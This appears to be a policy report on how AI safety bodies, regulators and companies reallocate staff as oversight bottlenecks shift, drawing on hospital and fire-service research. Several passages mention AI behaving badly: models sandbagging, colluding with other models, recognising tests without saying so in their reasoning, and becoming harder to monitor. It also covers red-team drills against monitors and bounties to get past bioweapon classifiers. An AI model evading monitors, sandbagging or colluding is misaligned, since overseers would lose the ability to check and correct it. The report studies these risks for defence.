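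Deeper access also let METR state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the summary for its supporters, so its praise for the project may be somewhat inflated. But assessing a whole company avoids evaluating models only at release, because METR could repeat the assessment on a schedule and include unreleased models.

The report came out on May 19, about seven weeks after the period it covered ended. That is quick for a study of four companies, but slow given METR's warning about the coming months. METR also needed the companies' consent, and access doesn't guarantee publication. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of the October assessment.

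### Finding qualified auditors

Access to documents may not help auditors much without access to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors need people to tell them where to look. He also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. If he is right, auditors would have to recruit a new kind of expert whenever a company created a new kind of job.

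Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This should help them notice problems sooner. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, warned Krywko of "cultural capture", meaning that evaluators who work beside the staff every day may become reluctant to criticize them. Embedded safety staff face a similar problem, except that the company also sets their pay, which it doesn't do for the evaluators.

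In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders are ready to "verify" safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are usually too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR, wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Publishing would let other scientists help with the work and judge which evaluators are competent. But evaluators already have little time, and publishing would take some of it for writing and for negotiating redactions.

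### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made progress without a law of its own, though it can't compel a company to share a model. The government founded it in November 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

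AISI has changed its priorities at least twice. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias. They also set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse, and none of these changes required an act of Parliament.

The second change was technical. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how people might lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems, based partly on 25 expert interviews. AISI then began using its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make an agent possible to monitor. An important one is whether the agent's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

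The first results came out on December 2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of these properties are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". AISI took about seven months to go from forecasting the problem to measuring it. It now calls the subject a priority, but it hasn't said how many people moved to it or what they stopped doing.

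AISI's directors had sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a broader warning three days earlier. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) stressed that they were highly uncertain but believed AI could outpace people's ability to keep it under control unless something changed. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

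Burnham read part of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, also shows how quickly demand for the government's help can change. Burnham said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A normal civil service recruitment round could easily take longer than that one-month surge.

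Burnham proposed four principles, including independent checks by experts who might work inside AI companies, though the checks would still need the companies' consent. On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any legal right to see models, require incident reports or halt a release. In AISI's case, a government can notice a problem and change its advice within days, but the authority to act on that advice may take years to obtain.

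### Moving staff under existing powers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also began as an AI safety institute, inside the government's standards agency. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to examine foreign AI systems, among other things. In July, a White House plan called for evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30. CAISI thus produced results on a new priority about ten weeks after the plan, or 17 weeks after it received its new mission.

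That is faster than any of the laws below, but it doesn't show that CAISI moved to the most important bottleneck, because political leaders chose the subject. An agency that takes up a new danger within ten weeks at a minister's request can also drop one that quickly.

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024, before the EU's AI Act was in force, and said in May that the office would employ more than 140 people. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2026, so the office had over two years to recruit and learn before its hardest work started. But planned headcounts are little evidence of how quickly staff can be redeployed, and neither the AI Office nor CAISI appears to have published how many experts it has moved from one risk to another or how long they took to become useful there.

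Some official work can speed up through a change of schedule alone. The International AI Safety Report, which dozens of governments support, appears once a year. Its writers admitted in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this was too slow, and they began publishing shorter updates between editions.

### From proposal to force

Lawmaking usually takes longer. The table counts from the month when someone formally proposed each law to the month when its duties begin.

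| Law | Proposed | Signed or adopted | Duties begin | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Up to 24; up to 36 for audits |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 52; 64 |
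| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 80; 88 |

The state laws cover much less than the EU's. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. California's 12 months exclude the time spent on an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The state took 23 months counting from that bill's introduction.

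Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Companies have until 2028 to arrange them. The delay may be necessary because there are few qualified auditors and they agree little on methods. Once the law applies, the bottleneck is likely to be finding people who can do a good audit.

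The EU's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment postponed them by 16 months for most systems and by a year for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to July 27, six days before the original deadline. The Commission had proposed it the previous November, so the postponement took eight months. Agreeing on the original rules had taken more than three years.

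A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for instance, but companies were waiting for European standards bodies to spell out what that meant in practice. After politicians passed the law, the bottleneck moved to the committees of engineers writing the standards.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call law's tendency to lag behind technology the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the term in the title of a 2011 book, long before AI companies began using "pacing" to mean slowing down.

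California's law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch the most capable ones. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The law probably still covers Anthropic, because a developer is covered if even one of its models passes the threshold, and later rounds of training count towards a model's total. But less than a year after the law took effect, its requirements for each new frontier model might not apply to some of the best ones.

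Slow procedure also has advantages. It gives the people a law will affect time to object, and gives courts and companies a reason to accept the result. An agency that could rewrite its own powers every month would adapt quickly, but people outside it would have little say. *Guardrails for growth* argues for more flexible regulation, but also insists that decisions about acceptable risk rest with a government that answers to Parliament.

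A law passed too early can also fail to cover newer kinds of AI. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added such rules before the Act passed. If they had finished in 18 months, the EU would have had a law written for the previous kind of AI and might have needed another long negotiation to change it.

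Broad standards can reduce the need for such changes. Since 1938, US law has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices without listing them all. The Federal Trade Commission has applied those words to websites and careless data security, which Congress could not have foreseen. A duty on AI developers to take reasonable care could similarly outlast any threshold based on the number of computing operations.

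The legal economist Louis Kaplow pointed out in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a broad standard takes less work to write than a precise rule but more work to apply, because someone has to decide what the standard means in each case. For AI, a regulator or judge would make that decision and would need experts, access to models and a method for telling reasonable care from negligence. Broad standards therefore move much of the work from legislatures to agencies, which can adapt faster only if they already have the staff.

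A legislature can also set the goals and powers in law and let an agency update the numbers, as the EU does for general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model trained with less compute. It can therefore respond to a finding like McCandlish's without waiting for the Act to be amended, though it first has to learn about the model. In the UK, AISI would still have to ask the company.

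## Research on adaptive capacity in hospitals, emergency services and other hazardous work

Governments can take years to gain new powers, but a fire department or a hospital may have to reassign staff within hours. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how organizations that do dangerous work cope with surprises. High-reliability research focuses on noticing problems early, resilience engineering on keeping capacity in reserve, and incident command research on reorganizing people quickly.

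### Noticing small failures

High-reliability research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The Berkeley group studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had few serious accidents. In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld tried to explain these safety records by what people did from moment to moment.

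Researchers who studied hazardous work described five habits. People in these workplaces treat small failures as possible signs of bigger ones, distrust simple explanations, keep track of front-line work and practice recovering from errors. They also let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. The first three habits should help an organization notice a new bottleneck, and the last should help it decide what to do.

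A seaman on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and later commended the seaman. OpenAI's responders had a more serious warning on June 27, but they let the test continue.

The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good records, so their studies can't show whether accident-prone organizations had the same habits. Later work compared better and worse performers. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, asked 1,685 nurses in 125 hospital units how much their colleagues showed these habits. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. But better-staffed units may have had more time for both the habits and good care.

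A hospital can also direct everyone's attention to one problem for a while. *Use of Safety Stand-Down Initiatives to Reduce Hospital Harm Events* describes a hospital that did this when infections or patient falls rose sharply. Afterwards, infections with the bacterium C. difficile dropped by 39.2%, bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins) by 78.9%, and patient falls by 20.4%. The study had no control group, and because the hospital acted when the counts were unusually high, some of them would probably have dropped anyway.

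### Asking for help before capacity runs out

David Woods calls the ability to stretch to handle surprises "graceful extensibility". Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes it as a system's ability to change itself in a new situation. The opposite is brittleness, in which a system works well up to its limit and then suddenly collapses.

Woods assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops, so every team will sometimes get close to its limit. To avoid collapse, a team has to watch how much capacity it has left and find more before it runs out. Neighboring teams can lend people or take over some of the load, but they have their own goals and may make things worse.

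Urban fire commanders know that if they wait to call for more crews until they definitely need them, the crews will arrive too late. The same is true of the invented company in the first section. Its twelve checkers could handle 120 RL environments a week, and 100 came in. If the number coming in had grown by 5 a week instead of jumping to 300, the team would have reached its limit after four weeks. New checkers took seven weeks to become competent after managers decided to move them, so if managers had waited until the team was full, the queue would have reached 140. To avoid any queue, they would have had to decide three weeks before the growth began.

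The Fyra, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels, shows what can happen without a reserve. When it entered service in December 2012, the operators canceled the existing train on the route. They withdrew the Fyra on January 17, 2013, after ice caused one train to lose a base plate, and passengers had no older service to use instead.

*Impact of ICU transfers on the mortality rate of patients with COVID-19* describes how France moved patients from crowded intensive care units (ICUs) to emptier ones during the first wave of the pandemic. The transfers relieved a bottleneck without retraining anyone.

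Woods's theory is hard to use for measurement. A hospital can count its empty beds, but no one can reliably measure how well its staff would handle something new. Drills give some idea. In one, a METR researcher acted as a misbehaving model inside Anthropic to test the company's monitors. But a drill covers only the surprises its designer can think of.

### Setting roles in advance

California's fire agencies developed the incident command system after they struggled to work together during wildfires in 1970. The first officer to arrive takes command and hands it over if someone better placed to lead arrives. If the fire grows, the commander opens sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and closes them as it shrinks. Each supervisor directs between three and seven people.

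This rule limits how much coordination a growing team needs. Under incident command, one commander could direct five team leaders, who would each direct six people. These 36 people would have 35 reporting lines, rather than the 630 pairs in the theory section. People would still sometimes have to talk across teams, but newcomers would know whom to ask.

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied a fire department that used the Incident Command System. They found that the system's very bureaucratic rules made the department flexible, because commanders could change the structure quickly, crews could improvise within limits, and everyone worked to keep a shared picture of the fire. Formal rules therefore don't have to make an organization slow to change, provided they also cover how to reorganize. But the study covered only one department and did not compare it with others that worked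 differently.

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) studied search and rescue in nine disasters for *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*. They had reservations about the Incident Command System, concluding that it works best when responders already belong to a community and the demands are routine for them. A security breach at an AI company might meet both conditions, since security staff practice for breaches. A model behaving in a way nobody has seen before is much less routine.

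### How much slack to keep

Teams that are always busy respond slowly even if they have enough capacity on average. Suppose one person judges a monitor's alerts, which come in at random and take five minutes each on average. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait depends on u, the share of time that the person is busy:

average wait = 5 minutes × u / (1 − u)

| Share of time busy | Average wait before someone looks at an alert |
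|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes |

Someone who is busy 80% of the time would meet OpenAI's 30-minute limit for serious alerts on average, though not every time, while someone who is busy 90% of the time usually would not. But a manager might think the company is wasting money on the first person, who is idle for a fifth of the day.

In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations. They measured slack by asking managers how much output would suffer if the department lost 10% of its staff time or its budget. Departments with moderate slack innovated more than those with very little or a lot. Their explanation is that slack leaves room for experiments but also makes people less strict about dropping bad projects.

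Innovating differs from moving to a new bottleneck, and the inverted U doesn't give a safety team a target for how much slack to keep. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* also casts doubt on how general the shape is. In its sample of US firms, most of the turning points lay outside the range of slack that firms had. More slack could help or hurt, depending on the kind of slack and whether the researchers looked at profits or sales growth.

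Evidence from hospitals is more directly relevant to emergencies. *Is there an association between hospital staffing levels and inpatient-COVID-19 mortality rates?* (Al-Amin, Islam and colleagues, 2022) used data on 95,915 US patients and found lower death rates at hospitals with more nurses and emergency physicians, though those hospitals may also have been better in other ways.

### Training teams for unfamiliar conditions

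Experiments on team training avoid this problem because the researchers decide which teams get the training. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) put 237 students into 79 three-person crews for a tank simulation. They varied whether the crews practiced working together, what briefing their leader gave, and whether the battlefield was familiar. Both kinds of preparation helped crew members form a shared understanding of how to work together. Crews with a better understanding communicated and performed better, and the link was stronger on unfamiliar battlefields.

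In cross-training, people learn parts of their colleagues' jobs. Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996) tested it on 40 pairs of students in a flight simulator, and the pairs who had learned each other's roles worked together better and performed better. In *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* (2008), Salas and colleagues combined results from 2,650 teams and found that various kinds of team training explained 12% to 19% of the variation in outcomes. This effect is useful, but many of the teams were students who had known each other for a few hours.

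If the invented company had taught its 24 engineers to check environments before March, it could have skipped most of the 28 days they spent becoming competent, cutting the lag from 112 days to about 84. Cross-training can't shorten the lag for a job that didn't exist at the time of the training.

### Moving hospital staff during COVID-19

The first wave of COVID-19 forced thousands of hospitals to move staff at once, and some measured what happened to patients. *Temporary ICUs during the COVID-19 pandemic first wave* (Zappella, Dirani and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-documented cases, a surgical ICU at Bichat hospital in Paris. The ICU tripled its beds within about three weeks in March and April 2020 by opening temporary units in the recovery room and two operating theaters.

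Most of the staff came from anesthesia. French anesthesiologists have at least two years of training in intensive care, although most don't regularly work in an ICU. A senior intensive care physician supervised each group of 6 to 12 beds, and the anesthesiologists and trainees each looked after three patients. Everyone followed a written protocol, and a daily meeting kept care consistent.

Of the 37 patients who started in a temporary unit, 32.4% died in intensive care, compared with 40.9% of the 22 who started in the regular unit. With so few patients, this is weak evidence that the temporary units were safe. By a rough calculation, their true death rate could have been up to 17 percentage points higher than the regular unit's. Most of the 37 also moved to the regular unit after a few days, and patients who needed dialysis went there from the start.

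A much larger study from Belgium, where hospitals added 800 ICU beds to an existing 2,000, is less reassuring. Taccone, Van Goethem and colleagues (2020), in *The role of organizational characteristics on the outcome of COVID-19 patients*, followed 1,747 ICU patients and compared those who arrived when COVID-19 patients had filled the hospital's normal share of beds with those who arrived when there was still room. After adjusting for age, illness and treatment, they estimated a 27% chance of death in full units and 21% in the others. Patients on ventilators also died more often in hospitals where new beds made up a larger share of the total.

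Taccone and colleagues could not tell which patients were in the new beds or how many nurses each unit had, so they could not attribute the extra deaths to redeployed staff. Smaller and less experienced hospitals had to create more beds, which may explain part of the pattern. *Case fatality inequalities of critically ill COVID-19 patients* studied 14,513 ICU patients in France and also found higher mortality in hospitals with less intensive care experience before the pandemic.

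Hospitals got people to the bedside quickly, but the new arrivals weren't always useful there. NYU Langone, a New York hospital, went from 12 general medical teams to as many as 29 in three weeks, with 272 volunteers from surgery, pediatrics and other departments, who were given a one-hour online orientation. Hauck, Hochman and colleagues (2021) surveyed the volunteers in *The COVID-19 Army*. 94% rated their support as somewhat or very effective, but only 63% said the same of their training. Many struggled with the electronic records, and some weren't sure how to work with the regular hospital physicians, especially when the volunteer was a department head. Hauck and colleagues did not compare patients' outcomes.

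A hospital in Novara, Italy, spent longer on this stage. Its new ICU staff worked beside experienced colleagues for ten days after their initial training, according to *Critical Care Surge Capacity to Respond to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Italy*.

Hiring was slower than moving existing staff. *Community Hospital Response to COVID-19 Outbreak* describes a hospital in New York State that hired 41 travel nurses, but licensing and medical checks kept the first of them from starting until April 9, 2020, five days after daily cases there peaked. The emergency department was understaffed during the surge and overstaffed once patient numbers dropped. AI companies could make the same mistake if they recruit for a bottleneck that has moved by the time the recruits arrive.

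Most hospitals moved people whose skills were close to what the ICU needed. In a German survey, *Workforce strategies during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 82.9% of hospitals moved anesthesiologists to the ICU, while 80.5% said they had not moved doctors who lacked intensive care training. At two Irish hospitals, nurses with no ICU experience fetched equipment, checked colleagues' protective clothing and helped turn patients over, according to *Challenges of Redeployment to ICU*. Simple jobs like these let newcomers help on the first day and gave the experts more time for difficult work.

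A hospital's authority over doctors also affected how many took on new work. *Physician Workforce Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic at an Academic Medical Center* (Jacobs, Korcak and Zetkulic, 2020) reports that 137 doctors employed by a New Jersey medical center took on hospital or support work, but only 3 of 321 independent internists did.

Moving staff can also cause problems outside the unit that receives them. In Japan, surgeons treated COVID-19 patients with no worse results than other doctors, but worked significantly more overtime (*Surgeons' involvement in COVID-19 treatment*). In US hospitals, *Hospital COVID-19 Burden and Adverse Event Rates* found that the more COVID-19 patients a hospital had in a given week, the more often it accidentally harmed patients, including those without COVID-19. *Prevention of Catheter-Related Infections and Complications* cites an analysis of 78 US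 hospitals in which bloodstream infections from central lines rose by 51% in the first six months of the pandemic. Redeployment was only one possible cause, alongside sick staff, isolation rules and exhaustion. But preventing these infections depends on routine steps that are easy to neglect when staff are attending to something more urgent.

### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no amount of good organization could make some technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he described these technologies as complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

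Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management, because people on the spot need freedom to work out what is going wrong in a complex system but need to follow central orders at once in a tightly coupled one. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can fail in new combinations. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

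Scott Sagan tested the idea on US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls, even though the forces' record of no accidental nuclear explosions looks like high reliability. In one close call, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the Greenland radar station it was watching as a backup to the warning system.

The Hugging Face break-in had some of the complexity that worried Perrow, because agents cooperated through a server meant only to supply software packages.

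A reasonable reply is that coupling depends partly on design. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, so they can't just stop and think. An AI company can usually halt a training run or an internal test and lose only time and money. Incident command also combines central control with local improvisation, since the commander sets the objectives and the crews choose how to meet them. Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that a system for learning from small incidents could connect Perrow's theory with high-reliability research. Even if some accidents are inevitable, people may have fewer accidents if they investigate near misses.

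This reply is weakest where nobody can stop the process. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't take back the copies. For decisions like that, Perrow's advice not to build some things at all is harder to dismiss.

### Familiar emergencies and unfamiliar work

Fires and patient surges are familiar events. A fire department knows roughly what skills the next fire will require, and French hospitals had anesthesiologists who already knew how to run a ventilator. Some AI safety work also has a reserve of people with relevant knowledge. The product engineers Anthropic moved to security in April 2026 knew the company's systems, and the people who repaired its RL environments had built them.

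A new model can also create work that nobody yet knows how to do, such as testing an agent that recognizes tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. A company can't cross-train people for that work in advance, and it has no experts to supervise newcomers. But it can keep some researchers free to investigate, which is closer to the experiments Nohria and Gulati discuss than to keeping a fire crew on standby.

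COVID-19 involved both kinds of problem, because hospitals knew how to ventilate patients but not which drugs would help. About 75% of the ICU patients in the Belgian study received hydroxychloroquine. Those patients were less likely to die, probably because doctors gave the drug to people who were less ill. Randomized trials later found no significant benefit. Belgium did not recommend corticosteroids, which reduce deaths, until mid-June, after randomized trials of them. Hospitals moved staff within weeks, but needed about three and a half months from the start of March to learn that a cheap and widely available drug worked.

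Doctors knew within weeks whether a patient had survived. A safety team that moves to a new problem may have no comparable result to check, so it could keep using an ineffective method for much longer than doctors used hydroxychloroquine. The surge in hospitals also ended. German anesthesiologists typically spent about eight weeks in the ICU and could then go back to the operating room, where the postponed operations still needed to be done. If AI keeps changing what limits safety work, a team that relies on borrowed staff may never get a quiet period in which to return them.

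## What AI companies and safety groups have tried or proposed

An AI company can help its oversight keep up by shortening a stage of the reallocation lag or by slowing the work that needs checking. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried both, and safety researchers have proposed more measures of each kind.

| Measure | Stage it should shorten | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
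| Capability thresholds | Noticing, deciding | In use since 2023 | Accounts by company staff |
| Public roadmap with dates | Deciding, moving resources | In use at Anthropic | Anthropic's own progress log |
| Reserved computing power | Moving resources | OpenAI promised it in 2023 but didn't deliver | None |
| Staff rotation | Moving resources, becoming competent | Temporary moves only | None on how fast people learned |
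| Early model access for safety teams | Becoming competent | Mostly a proposal | None |
| Safety pipelines built in advance | Becoming competent, taking effect | Partly in use | One comparison, by Anthropic |
| Fixed wait before internal use | None, but it delays the new demand | 14 days at Anthropic | Forecasting models only |
| Pacing based on safety cases | None, but it can stop the work | Proposal | None |

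### Thresholds that trigger prepared action

A company that sets a capability threshold commits in advance to certain safeguards if a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Tests should then help staff notice when a model has reached the threshold, and staff should have already made most of the decision about how to respond. They can also start building the safeguards before any model reaches it. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI.

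In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes the work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decided on exemptions, and made sure that partner platforms ran the same classifiers. These people had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky believes they cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal, and that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy.

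A public threshold may therefore help with safety teams' lack of authority over other teams' staff (see the theory section). But Karnofsky was judging a policy he had worked on, and he isn't sure this goal deserved so much effort.

Karnofsky is less happy with the effect on security. The policy led staff to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's network. He worries that Anthropic neglected many smaller, duller improvements as a result. Less than two months after he wrote this, the company's security team began the April effort, much of which was ordinary engineering. A threshold can keep people working on the bottleneck its writers expected, even after a different one has become more important.

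Thresholds also depend on tests that give clear results. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without waiting for an answer, because it couldn't make a good enough case that the risk was low. Companies can respond much faster under a rule triggered by doubt than under one that requires proof, but doubt is a weaker argument for asking other companies or governments to act.

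### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The old policy implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It had an escape clause for cases in which competitors were not taking similar precautions, but many people thought the commitment was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause, kept the ASL-3 safeguards, and turned some of the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

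Anthropic argues that one company can't meet the highest standards alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also says that if one company stopped while others carried on, less careful developers could end up in the lead.

Karnofsky gives another reason, which bears on the reallocation lag. If staff had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down, so they felt great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable judgments. Still, a threshold meant to help staff notice a change sooner can delay them if crossing it has severe consequences.

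The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Mowshowitz also agrees with TIME's description of the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but warmed to it, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they object that the company now sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

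Anthropic has also been revising the policy faster. The first version lasted almost 13 months, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 lasted 37 days, and by May 26 the policy had reached version 3.3. A policy that is easy to revise can keep up when the bottleneck changes, but other teams have less reason to rearrange their work around a rule that may change next month.

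### A public roadmap

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals that the company reports on publicly. Karnofsky expects staff to work hard on them because failure would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He admits he can't be confident this will work as well as the old commitments did. Anthropic keeps a dated log of what happened to each goal.

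| Goal | Target date | Outcome by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot R&D, phase 1 | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Automated red-teaming that outdoes the company's bug bounties | January 1, 2027 | Achieved early |
| Policy roadmap for governments | Not in the log | Achieved in July |
| Training and auditing models to follow Claude's constitution | Not in the log | Partly achieved, then retired |
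| "Leveling up across the board" in security | July 1, 2027 | In progress, with two areas added |
| Central, AI-monitored records of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | In progress |

The Moonshot R&D goal covered two unusual security projects. In one, staff built a prototype research environment with extreme security, including isolation from outside networks. In the other, they built a tool to check that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, so that nobody can tamper with it unnoticed.

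On May 5, ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it by 138 days to free resources for the many smaller improvements in "Leveling up across the board", which it judged would do more for safety. The decision came about a month after the April security effort began. This is a rare dated record of a company moving effort from one safety problem to another, and it also shows the tradeoff, which a staffing announcement usually doesn't.

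Anthropic announced on October 19 that it had broadly completed both projects, though it had done little on physical security because it prioritized other work. While building the output checker, staff also added digital signatures to all internal model traffic, which had caught one harmless glitch. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, and they can't easily tell a sensible change of priorities from a missed deadline.

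Independent tests of the company's security would be better evidence. The nearest thing so far is press reports of outside researchers who said they had got inside Anthropic, linked in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). One report is from October 26, months after the April effort ended and more than eight months before "Leveling up" was due to end.

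Work on the automated red-teaming goal produced the only direct comparison of speed. Between April and September, Anthropic ran bounties that paid outsiders to find ways past its biological weapons classifiers. It then had its own automated system try the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

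If that speed holds up, staff could learn within two days whether a new classifier has a serious weakness. But Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and judged the results, and it has not yet published the details. All 24 results also come from the same eight questions. As in Project Glasswing, finding weaknesses faster will make fixing them the bottleneck.

### Computing power, staff and early access

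*The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, says the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, including enough computing power. A company can reserve computing power for safety in advance, so that a team with a new problem doesn't have to argue for it. OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the share it was promised, so its history doesn't show whether reserving computing power helps.

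OpenAI's 2026 monitoring rule also sets aside computing power, but the amount grows whenever the company runs more agents. The rule doesn't help safety researchers who want to run experiments. For them, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, which would protect that work when managers are busy with a launch.

Companies have moved staff to safety for limited periods, as Anthropic did in April, with exit criteria for each team's return. A standing rotation would go further by having some engineers do security or evaluation work every few months, even without an emergency. The cross-training studies suggest that this would shorten the learning stage. No AI company appears to have published results from such a rotation.

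The worked example in the theory section suggested that giving safety teams new models first could greatly reduce the time to clear a backlog. Nobody has tested this inside a company by giving some teams a model early and comparing them with others.

### Building safety pipelines in advance

A safety team that gets a head start with a new model can lose much of it working out how to use the model. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says he wants safety teams to build pipelines into which they can plug any new model on the day it arrives, much as AI coding tools improve immediately when a better model comes out. He suspects that companies already have such pipelines for capability work, for example to turn each large model into a smaller one that is nearly as good.

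Hobbhahn distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people have designed, such as writing test scenarios, attacking a model's defenses or labeling what parts of a model respond to. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas. He thought existing models were ready for much of pipeline automation but doubted they were good enough for research automation.

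One of his examples is a pipeline for monitoring. Before a new model arrives, the team prepares tests of whether it would collude with another model, deliberately underperforms or is badly misaligned. The team also prepares the tasks it wants done, such as building better environments for training monitors. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and puts it to work straight away if it passes or if an older, trusted model can watch it.

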